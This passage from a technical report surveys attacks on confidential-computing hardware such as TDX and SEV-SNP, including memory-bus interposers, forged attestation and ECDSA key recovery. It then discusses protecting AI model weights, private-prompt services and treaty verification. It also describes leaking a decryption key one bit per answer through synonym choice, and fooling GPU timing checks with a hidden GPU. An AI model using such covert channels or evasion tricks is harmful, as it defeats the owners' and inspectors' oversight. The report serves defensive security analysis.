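A host can also watch which parts of memory a guest uses without interrupting every instruction. *TDXRay*, a 2026 study by researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, combined four techniques to trace a TDX guest's memory accesses by page and by cache line.

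Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) calls this "architecturally permitted observation" and tells developers to write software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. AMD considers such techniques known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's advice is sound for cryptographic libraries, whose developers have followed it for years. It is much harder to apply to a whole AI service, which processes text in many ways that depend on what the user typed.

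#### HyperTheft and visible ciphertext

On AMD machines, a hypervisor has traditionally been able to read a guest's ciphertext and tell when a value returns to the same address. Schlüter and colleagues cite two studies, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used these patterns to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

The weights don't change while a model runs, but the program keeps writing intermediate results that depend on them. An attacker who records enough of the resulting changes in encrypted memory can infer something about the weights. HyperTheft shows that memory encryption alone doesn't guarantee that a model stays secret, although there seems to be no public demonstration of the attack on a large language model. A model that runs on a GPU would be harder to attack, because its weights and most of its intermediate results are in the GPU's memory rather than the guest's.

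Two other attacks, Relocate+Vote and Heracles, let the host learn more from a guest's ciphertext. They use a legitimate SEV-SNP function to move the guest's pages to other physical addresses, which gets around the address-dependent part of the encryption. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which Shen and Qin list among the additions after the EPYC 7003 generation. It hides ciphertext from the host but does not prevent single-stepping or conceal memory access patterns.

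### How to recognise a patched machine

A customer who doesn't trust the host can't rely on its assurance that it has installed the updates. Google Cloud, for instance, announced that it had applied the fixes for Fabricked and for the TDX flaws of February and August 2026, and that customers didn't need to act. A customer who wants evidence has to check the version numbers in the attestation report.

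AMD gives these minimum values for the SNP firmware version on a machine with the Fabricked fix:

| Processors | Minimum SNP version |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 0x1D, with the "mitigation bit" at 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 | 0x5 |

A customer who set the EPYC 7003 limit at 0x18 because of EntrySign, and never raised it, would accept a machine that is still vulnerable to Fabricked. The fix comes only in a boot firmware update, so installing it requires a server restart.

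In the published Fabricked attack, the host forges only the guest's measurement in the attestation report. The PSP supplies the firmware version separately, so a strict version check should still expose an unpatched machine.

Intel started a TCB recovery for TDX after announcing the February flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the recoveries that apply to each processor, and a customer's software can compare a report with Intel's signed reference values. The customer can also check in the report that migration is disabled, as Swidowski and colleagues advised until operators had installed the fix. Customers who need migration should set a policy that rejects destinations with old security versions. Otherwise the host could move a guest from a patched server to a vulnerable one after the customer's check.

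Version checks only help against a flaw once customers know which version to demand. Manufacturers tell cloud companies about flaws first so that the companies can prepare updates, but in confidential computing those companies may be the attackers, as Schlüter and colleagues observe. AMD released the Fabricked fixes for its main server processors by mid-December 2025 but didn't publish the minimum versions until 14 April 2026.

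The other weakness affects only the EPYC 7003 series. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, so a report from one of those processors no longer proves that the operator has patched the machine, whatever versions the report lists.

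## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A malicious host who can open the server's case can also attack the wires between the processor and the memory modules. Everything a confidential virtual machine stores in main memory crosses these wires as ciphertext. Since 2024, researchers have defeated this encryption without learning the memory keys, using equipment costing between $10 and $1,000.

### Two ways to exploit ciphertext

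A technical paper by Intel describes the simpler attack, in which an attacker observes the memory bus and builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents. This works because equal data at the same address gives equal ciphertext. Each 64-byte cache line has four blocks, and each block needs its own dictionary. If a block can hold only 16 different values, the attacker needs only 16 entries to read it from then on.

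An attacker can also make the processor read old or misplaced ciphertext. Without a freshness guarantee, the attacker can save a line of ciphertext and put it back later, or stop a new line from replacing it. Aliasing, which makes two physical addresses lead to the same memory cells, lets the attacker reach protected ciphertext through an unprotected address.

Physical attacks on encrypted memory used to need expensive equipment. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes MEMBUSTER, an attack that recorded the memory addresses a program used, which was possible because processors send them unencrypted. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for this kind of bus-monitoring setup, but they built their own for under $1,000.

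### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Every memory module contains a small configuration chip that stores its capacity, which the boot firmware reads at each start. BadRAM, published in December 2024, rewrote this chip so that the module appeared larger than it was. The extra addresses led to memory cells already in use, so two addresses, called aliases, could reach the same cell. The equipment cost about $10, and the method worked with both DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of server memory. On AMD machines, BadRAM used the aliases to forge SEV-SNP attestation for a guest that contained a backdoor.

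An attacker can reconfigure some modules without opening the case, because their makers left the configuration chip writable by software. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack called Download More RAM that uses such modules to bypass Windows' strongest memory protections. An attacker with privileged access runs a script that creates the aliases, restarts the computer and turns off its antivirus software. The researchers estimate that the vulnerable product lines account for more than half of the high-performance consumer memory market. They tested the attack against Windows protections but did not test it against TDX or SEV-SNP.

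Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks for aliases at boot. Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, gets past this check because its interposer stays inactive until the check is over. Flipping a switch then makes the interposer redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). The DDR4 interposer costs $50, according to the abstract of its inventors' conference talk, reproduced in cysecstream (2026).

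Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the attacker could read and write any data in Intel's SGX enclaves, but lists only falsified attestation for AMD's SEV-SNP. The results probably differ because SGX uses one key for all its enclaves, while SEV-SNP gives each guest a separate key. With a shared key, ciphertext from a victim's page decrypts correctly if the attacker's own enclave later occupies the same address.

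WireTap, which appeared at the same time, is a passive attack that only observes memory traffic. Its developers attached a DDR4 interposer to a server with a 3rd generation Xeon processor and extracted an SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. With the key, the team forged SGX reports and joined the test network of Secret Network, the blockchain that the *SGX.Fail* researchers had broken into three years earlier. The network then sent them the secret from which it derives its encryption keys.

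### Voltage attacks on AMD's security processor

Physical access also lets an attacker disturb the processor itself. In 2021 a team led by Robert Buhren briefly changed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor (PSP) while it was starting. This caused an error in the signature check, so the PSP ran the team's firmware instead of AMD's. The team could then extract the secrets from which the chip's attestation keys are derived and use them to forge attestation reports. The attack did not rely on any other exploit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*.

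Buhren's team had to handle each machine it attacked. The later software attack by Shen and Qin removed that need on EPYC Milan.

### TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. It extended WireTap's method to DDR5, and so to TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. The researchers built the interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, instruments that capture fast electrical signals. Their equipment was too slow for DDR5 at full speed, so they slowed down the memory bus.

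The researchers could record only one DDR5 channel through the interposer, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which gives 16 channels. They worked out which addresses used the recorded channel and changed the host's kernel to place the data they wanted there. They also had to force the data out of the processor's caches, since nothing crosses the bus while a program works from a cache.

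The team's main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, an SGX enclave that certifies the keys a machine uses to sign attestation reports. Both SGX and TDX depend on it, so it matters even to customers who use only TDX. The team extracted its private key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system classed as "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With that key they could certify their own signing key and make a valid report for any software on any computer. The essay on permissionless TEEs reports that they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and that the report still passed verification at the highest trust level.

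#### How one leaked number reveals the key

The enclave signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. The signer has a permanent private key d, and for each signature also picks a secret one-time number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k and a public point on the curve, and then

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n,

where h is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n.

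Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, r, s and n. The equation still contains two unknowns, d and k, so it doesn't reveal the key. If k leaks, only d is left. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d, and therefore

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

This takes little work. For example, let n = 13, k = 7, r = 3, h = 4 and s = 12.

1. s·k = 12 × 7 = 84, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 13.
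2. 6 − 4 = 2.
3. Dividing by 3 means multiplying by 9, because 3 × 9 = 27 leaves a remainder of 1. So 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 5.

The private key is d = 5. A real signature uses 256-bit numbers, which make guessing k hopeless, but the calculation is the same.

The enclave leaked k through repeated ciphertext. To calculate r, the software multiplies the public point by k. It prepares a table of small multiples, then works through k a few bits at a time, copying the table entry that matches each group of bits. With 4-bit groups, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit k would have 64 groups. Chuang and colleagues made a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. Each time the software copied an entry, they looked up its ciphertext and learned a few more bits of k, so they needed to observe only one signature.

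Constant-time software, the usual defence against side channels, doesn't help here. It keeps its timing and memory addresses independent of secrets, but it still has to store the entry it selects, and an attacker can tell from the ciphertext which one it was. The team used this to extract signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code in a guest on an AMD Zen 5 processor. The machine had ciphertext hiding turned on, but that feature does not cover the memory bus.

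#### AI workloads that passed attestation

The researchers also used the forged reports against dstack, Phala Network's software for running packaged programs in TDX guests. They ran two programs that relied on it, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Neither had any TEE protection, but both passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation because the researchers could present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from theirs. A user of that language model could have checked both the CPU and GPU reports and still sent prompts to a machine that exposed them.

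This result relied on a genuine report from an uncompromised NVIDIA GPU and a forged TDX report that hid the fact that the GPU belonged to another machine. An attacker could use the same reports to persuade a model's owner to release the key that decrypts the weights. Reading the weights off the bus would be much harder, because a dictionary works only on blocks with few possible values, and a block of weights can take a huge number of values.

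The team showed that an attacker doesn't need Intel's attestation key either. They extracted a private key directly from Secret Network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key. They also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum, and showed that a dishonest operator could profit from seeing the transactions early. According to the essay, they used a non-production copy for this attack. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

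### DDRop

TEE.fail could only observe DDR5 traffic, and changes to DDR5's command format make Battering RAM's aliasing impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that interferes with DDR5 by discarding writes. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, announced the attack in September 2026.

The parts for one interposer and its controller cost $159 when the team built ten sets, not counting assembly or development. The board runs at DDR5's normal speed, so the attacker doesn't have to slow the memory, which somebody might notice. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest through software.

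DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors. If a command is faulty, the module ignores it and alerts the processor. DDRop introduces an error into a write command and then blocks the alert. The old data stays in memory and decrypts normally when the processor reads it back.

#### From a discarded write to a forged report

The researchers used discarded writes to take over TDX's private page tables, which only the TDX module is supposed to control.

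1. The attacker runs a TDX guest of their own and leaves prepared ciphertext in a page of memory.
2. The hypervisor offers that page to the TDX module as a new page table for the guest.
3. The module fills the table with empty entries, but the interposer discards those writes.
4. The processor decrypts the prepared ciphertext and treats it as genuine page-table entries. The attacker's guest can now reach any physical address.

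This part worked every time. What the attacker can do next depends on TDX's integrity mode.

Under logical integrity, the default mode, the attacker's guest can overwrite the page that holds a victim's settings. As in the Fabricked attack on AMD machines, the new contents decrypt to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

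1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%.

The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext, which leaves no sign of tampering in the victim's attestation.

Cryptographic integrity stops this attack because its check value depends on the key, so a write by another guest is detected. It doesn't stop attackers from changing their own guest's settings, which are encrypted with that guest's key. In both modes, the researchers replaced their guest's launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the TDX module then supplied the false measurement for the attestation report.

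The stronger mode would therefore protect a guest from the debugging attack if it already held the weights, but an AI company could still give the weights' key to an impostor. Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop doesn't require the attacker to steal an attestation key. The component versions in the attestation report can all be correct, so checking for updates wouldn't help.

The results on AMD are weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can make SEV-SNP guests continue with old data, but they demonstrated the forged attestation only on TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. CacheWarp, a software attack with much the same effect, showed that old data can still be harmful.

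| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | False capacity creates aliases at start-up | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | $50 | Interposer creates aliases after start-up | Reading and writing SGX data; forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches repeated ciphertext | Stolen SGX attestation key |
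| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches repeated ciphertext | Stolen key for SGX and TDX attestation; OpenSSL keys from SEV-SNP |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Forged TDX measurements; victim's memory under logical integrity |

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't deny these results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers, and no integrity or replay protection. It cited a 2021 paper that had already described these limits, and it assigned no CVE identifiers to the flaws. Intel extended that position to the 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat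 model excludes physical attacks. It gave the same response to aliasing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies also took this position on DDRop.

De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Their attack needs only one short visit to the server, which they say a technician or contractor who works there every day could make. Someone could also fit an interposer or swap in a modified memory module before the server reaches the data centre, or a government could compel the provider to give it access.

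How likely an interposer attack is depends on who holds the server. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an attack there would involve too many people to stay secret easily. It was written by someone who works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, and he worries more about quiet legal pressure. He points out that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. That number is weak evidence for this threat, because a demand for records is not an order to attack a running server. Legal compulsion remains possible, but a government that can compel the operator may not need an interposer.

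Physical barriers offer no protection when the operator is the attacker. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that passed attestation, wherever it was. An attack as cheap and quick as TEE.fail, which costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes by the essay's figures, defeats the purpose of the hardware for these networks. According to the essay, every network that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had extra controls on who could join or added them. Intel advises customers to consider a platform's physical protection, and says owners can identify the machines they control by their certificates.

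#### Exclusions and public claims

The companies state these exclusions in technical documents that many customers never read. In October 2025, the news site Ars Technica compared the exclusions with public statements by chipmakers and by companies that use TEEs. Some of these statements promised or implied protection against someone with physical access, including some about servers in remote places where such access is a leading danger.

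Intel's documents are not entirely consistent either. An earlier Intel white paper says that TDX strengthens a guest's defence against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including capturing, relocating and aliasing its contents. Intel's April 2026 technical paper makes weaker claims. It lists confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" in both integrity modes. It lists no physical integrity protection under logical integrity, and only partial protection under cryptographic integrity.

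The white paper excluded replay, so Intel never promised to stop an attack like DDRop. TEE.fail is harder to reconcile with the white paper, since a reader could reasonably take a defence against "capturing" memory contents to cover an interposer that records them. The exclusion makes sense for a customer who trusts the cloud company and fears only intruders on the network. But the operator owns the building and employs the guards, so the exclusion fits poorly with the advertised claim that customers no longer have to trust the operator.

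A company can fix an attack that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let somebody run code on the PSP. AMD places the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but by mid-December 2025 it had released fixes for its main EPYC server processors, because firmware was enough to block the attack. Intel, by contrast, told the TEE.fail team that no microcode update can change how its processors encrypt memory.

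### What new hardware could do

The cheapest improvement is to lock the configuration chip on every memory module, as the memory industry's standards body already recommends. That would stop attackers from creating aliases through software, but not with an interposer.

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity to protect against aliasing, and lists 5th generation Xeon processors and the main performance versions of Xeon 6 as supporting it. Cryptographic integrity would also block DDRop's debugging attack, but it leaves less room for correcting ordinary memory errors. It does not protect against dictionaries or against forged measurements in the attacker's own guest.

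To defeat dictionaries, the processor has to produce different ciphertext each time it writes the same data. It could include a counter in the encryption and increment it at every write, though the counters would require extra memory and traffic. Counters alone would stop an attacker who only watches, but an active attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. Detecting that replay also requires a tree like the one Intel dropped from SGX.

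Software can imitate part of this on existing processors. If a program puts 8 new random bytes into every 16-byte block each time it writes the block, repeated values no longer produce recognisable ciphertext. Intel warns that adding the random bytes only once just enlarges the dictionary. The method doubles the space the data needs, which is trivial for a 32-byte key but not for everything an AI service handles. Developers would also have to rewrite their cryptographic libraries to protect every intermediate result, and the method would not give the data freshness.

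Another approach is to secure the connection instead of tracking every line. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes adding a small amount of security logic to the memory chips, so that the processor can detect replayed data without a tree. In simulations, the design performed within 1% of memory that has encryption but no replay protection. However, processor and memory manufacturers would both have to adopt it, and operators would have to buy new modules.

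Manufacturers can also put the memory inside the processor's package, as NVIDIA does with the H100, but this memory is much smaller and its size is fixed. The confidential virtual machine that decrypts the weights and checks the GPU's report still uses ordinary memory modules, so an attacker can try to steal the keys from those.

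## Protecting model weights and user data in practice

How much these attacks matter depends on who holds the server and whom its users distrust. An AI lab guarding its model weights has to worry about intruders, its own staff and, if it rents its servers, the cloud company. People who send private messages to an AI service may distrust the company that runs it. A government or treaty body that checks how someone else uses AI chips has the hardest job, because the party being checked owns the chips and can open every server.

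### Guarding a lab's weights

A lab with its own servers controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building, so confidential computing mainly limits what an intruder or a dishonest administrator can do. On rented servers, the cloud company controls all three, and the lab depends on the company's guards as well as on the encryption. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology adds significant protection but has known limits and lacks security certifications.

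Renting from several companies increases the risk. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that every operator who holds a secret is another place to steal it from. Suppose that three companies each have a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%.

#### How long a theft takes

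The 140 GB of weights in a model with 70 billion parameters amount to 1,120 gigabits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes

1,120 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

A thief who first compresses the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality, can transfer them in less than 5 minutes. A 32-byte decryption key fits in a single network packet.

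A lab can slow the theft of the weights by limiting outgoing traffic, because a chatbot sends out little except text. If a server produces 1,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, it needs only 4 KB per second. At that speed the weights would take

140 GB ÷ 4 KB per second = 35 million seconds, or about 405 days.

Limiting outbound traffic protects a large service less. With 1,000 such servers, the legitimate traffic alone is 4 MB per second, enough to carry the weights out in under 10 hours. A thief would have to replace every answer to use all of it, which customers would notice immediately. Using 1% of the traffic would be far less obvious and take about 40 days, so the lab also has to look for unusual traffic within the limit. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it tightened security for one of its models. These limits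 can hinder researchers who need to move large files between sites.

No practical traffic limit can stop malicious code from leaking the decryption key. The code could hide one bit in each answer, for example by choosing between two synonyms, and leak a 256-bit key in 256 answers. The key is useless without the encrypted weights, but labs may keep those in ordinary storage or backups, where a thief could have copied them months earlier. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect a stolen copy. A lab therefore has to apply the same traffic limits to the encrypted file and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. Forged attestation reports, such as those from TEE.fail, are dangerous because they can get the key released to a machine that should have failed.

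#### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
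| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommends confidential computing as one of many measures. For SL5, its highest security level, it also calls for completely isolated networks, physical limits on bandwidth, and new hardware that lets people use the weights without being able to extract them. The SL5 Task Force has been working out this level in more detail since 2025.

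The recent physical attacks don't fit this scale well. A level 3 attacker can easily afford the parts for DDRop. For these attacks, access to the building separates the levels, so a lab that aims for SL4 or SL5 has to give as much attention to its technicians and suppliers as to its processors.

### Services that promise private prompts

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service that is meant to hide users' data even from the company. In all three, the user's device checks evidence about the server before sending anything private. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and anonymous tokens replace the account name. An insider who has compromised one server should therefore be unable to direct a chosen person's requests to it.

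| Service | Hardware trusted | What outsiders can inspect | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, own servers | Apple's processors | Every production software image, and some source code | Sealed servers with tamper switches |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs, Google's Titan chip | All binaries, by Apple's promise | Google's data centres, with a ledger of the hardware |
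| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Programs and the list of approved servers, but not models or system prompts | Guarded data centres |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google's TPUs and Titan | Hashes of server programs, and audit summaries | Google's data centres |

#### Apple

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. Administrators have no tool for reading a request, even during an outage. The servers generate new random encryption keys for the data volume at each restart, so anything left on it becomes unreadable. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match software in a public log, and Apple promises to publish that software within 90 days. Apple also provides tools for running a version of the software on a Mac, so researchers can test it without access to a data centre.

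Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes a skilled attacker with physical access in its threat model. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and several teams check the server again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple accepts that somebody may still break into a few machines, so it makes each request readable only by a small group of servers, chosen by a load balancer that doesn't know who sent it. One compromised server would yield a small, random share of requests. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide physical security for some of the buildings (Apple, 2026).

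In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, on hardware that Google Cloud identifies as Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone there. Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base (TCB) and promises to publish them too. For components that could leak user data, it requires the evidence to come from at least two independent manufacturers.

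Checking the hypervisor with a second chip is a sensible precaution against attacks like DDRop, which need a hostile hypervisor as well as an interposer. An attacker would have to fool TDX and also hide the altered hypervisor from the second chip. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so early users did not have all of them.

Ordinary bugs remain a problem on any hardware. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, CVE-2026-20685. Such flaws let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

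#### Meta

Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the app contains AMD's root key and a list of the oldest component versions it will accept. It also checks the server's software against a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare. Meta releases the software to eligible researchers. If the AI needs to search the web, the protected server can send out up to five unencrypted queries of 100 characters each per prompt, though users can turn searching off.

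Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found before the system launched, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the attestation measurement, so an insider could have used the file to run code that recorded messages, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.

The guest also accepted ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware, from the hypervisor without measuring them. A hostile hypervisor could have invented devices and had them granted access to the guest's private memory. The essay on permissionless TEEs reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced such an attack, called BadAML, on a real SEV-SNP server, and that Google Cloud's virtual machines also receive these tables unmeasured. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the guest's own kernel carries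 out the access.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. One fix added a random number from the client to each attestation report so that attackers couldn't reuse old reports. Other researchers later found that this design was open to relay attacks.

Meta's answer to physical attacks is weaker than Apple's. Meta acknowledges that the H100's memory and the NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs are unencrypted, but says that NVLink's high speed and a lack of commercial equipment for tapping it reduce the risk. Speed didn't protect DDR5 memory from the TEE.fail attack, because the researchers slowed the bus down. Trail of Bits got Meta to restrict which processors its system accepts, and Meta now records approved servers in the public log.

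The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) also reviewed the system and judged that attacks on specific individuals are infeasible as long as Meta doesn't collude with outside partners such as Cloudflare and Fastly. Fastly distributes the public keys the app uses to encrypt its requests to Meta's gateway.

#### Google

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system whose front end runs in AMD confidential virtual machines and whose Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's own AI processors. Google says it has hardened the TPU servers to give protection comparable to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The user's device checks the front end, which relies on Google's internal system to check everything behind it. By default, no data may leave through logs, monitoring or crash reports.

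In this first version, Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, so an outsider could tell that a program had changed but not what it did. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service but excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google released a tamper-proof public record of the system's server software and the results of an independent audit. Google also plans to let the AI remember users' information between sessions. It would store this information encrypted, with the keys only on users' devices, and a protected server would decrypt it briefly for each request. Memory would make the service more useful, but a break-in while the data is decrypted could expose months of personal history instead of one question.

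#### Anthropic

Anthropic has published a design study rather than a description of a running service. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), written alongside a longer paper with the security company Pattern Labs, proposes decrypting prompts only inside attested virtual machines. The same approach could protect the weights. The design covers accelerators with their own confidential mode as well as those without one, which would be controlled by a trusted virtual machine. The trusted hardware would therefore vary by server type.

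Outsiders can read the design, but there appears to be no public log of Claude's server software comparable to Apple's. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so they control physical access to those servers.

#### Who makes the lock

Apple and Google each designed some of the hardware meant to keep them from reading users' data, so users who distrust either company still have to rely on its hardware. Meta buys its processors from AMD and NVIDIA, so it would need their help, or a flaw in their products, to read the data. However, AMD's security guarantees exclude physical attacks, and Meta owns or controls the buildings where the processors run.

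In all three services, the company also writes the software on the user's phone that checks the server, so a malicious update could skip the check. Public logs and published programs make this riskier for the company, since a researcher might find it, but users still rely on someone to examine those logs and programs.

### Checking AI agreements when the owner is the suspect

A treaty might limit how much computing power a country may use to train a model. Inspectors would then want evidence from the chips themselves, and the country would want to keep its models and data secret.

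Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that can attest how a developer trained or changed a model. The developer runs the job inside a TDX guest with an H100. The guest hashes the inputs, the operation and the outputs, adds the GPU's attestation, and puts the result into a signed TDX report. A verifier could learn that a particular model came from a particular dataset without seeing either.

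Training programs usually read large datasets from disk in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. The researchers use a hash that ignores order. In a simple version, the guest adds up the hashes of the records:

H(a) + H(b) + H(c) = H(c) + H(a) + H(b).

The system slowed common operations by less than 11%. Its threat model excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs, both of which a cheating state could use. A report also covers only the jobs that the owner chose to run in the system, so secret training on other chips would go unreported. Inspectors would need to account for every large group of chips before concluding that a country was complying.

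#### Counting calculations on the chip

Ansari examines proposals for chips that count their own calculations. One would scatter thousands of small control circuits across the chip, so that a cheater would have to defeat many of them. Another would route all the chip's traffic through a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but could slow the chip down. A third would reuse the performance counters that the H100 already has. This option is the cheapest, but it is also the weakest because the owner's software can access those counters.

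Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all. Simpler methods are available sooner. Cloud companies can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that inspectors can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The inspector sends the GPU puzzles at regular intervals and times the answers, because a GPU that is secretly busy with something else should answer late. Some puzzles require many parallel guesses, some a long chain of steps, and some large matrix multiplications like those in AI training. Another test checks whether data is really in the GPU's memory.

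The puzzles use power and computing time. The researchers call the results indicators rather than proof. A late answer doesn't show what the GPU was doing, and an owner might also be able to answer on time by using a hidden GPU of the same type nearby.

Ansari argues that verification hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than impossible. That seems the right standard here. A seal on the memory modules would not stop an interposer, but an inspector who found the seal broken would know to stop trusting the machine's reports. If China were the country under inspection, it would be unlikely to accept evidence that depends entirely on keys held by American chipmakers, since it has already accused Nvidia of hiding tracking technology in the H20.

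### Defences layer by layer

Most of the available defences are ordinary administrative work, but two need explaining. The first is an independent chip that verifies a server's firmware at boot, before the server is given any secrets. Google uses its Titan chip to withhold a server's working key until the software has passed this check. Caliptra is an open-source design for a similar unit that manufacturers can build into their own processors and accelerators. The second is rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a version with known flaws.

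| Layer and defence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Management Engine: turn off AMT | Technicians lose remote repair of PCs | The ME still runs, and servers with SPS have no AMT to turn off |
| BMC: put it on an isolated network | Separate network equipment and stricter logins | An intruder on that network, or with root access to the server, may still reach it |
| Boot firmware: use an independent checking chip | New or custom hardware | Approved firmware can have flaws, and the chip's maker needs to be honest |
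| All firmware: update it and block rollback | Restarts, and no way back from a faulty update | Flaws nobody has fixed yet, and old signatures nobody has revoked |
| Devices: enforce the IOMMU from start-up | Some lost speed and occasional crashes with older software | Memory that the host or guest shares with a device by mistake |
| Attestation: require a minimum SVN | Services stop on machines that are waiting for updates | Unknown flaws, and forged versions on EPYC 7003 |

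A lab with limited time should probably start by securing the BMC network and updating firmware. Both cost little compared with new hardware, and attackers have exploited flaws in BMC and boot firmware against real victims.

Checks for minimum firmware versions are easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp accepted the version number in the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's certificate for the chip, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer number. Meta now checks the certificate, which AMD signs. This works unless an attacker has extracted the chip's root seed, as Shen and Qin did on the EPYC 7003 series.

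#### Physical custody

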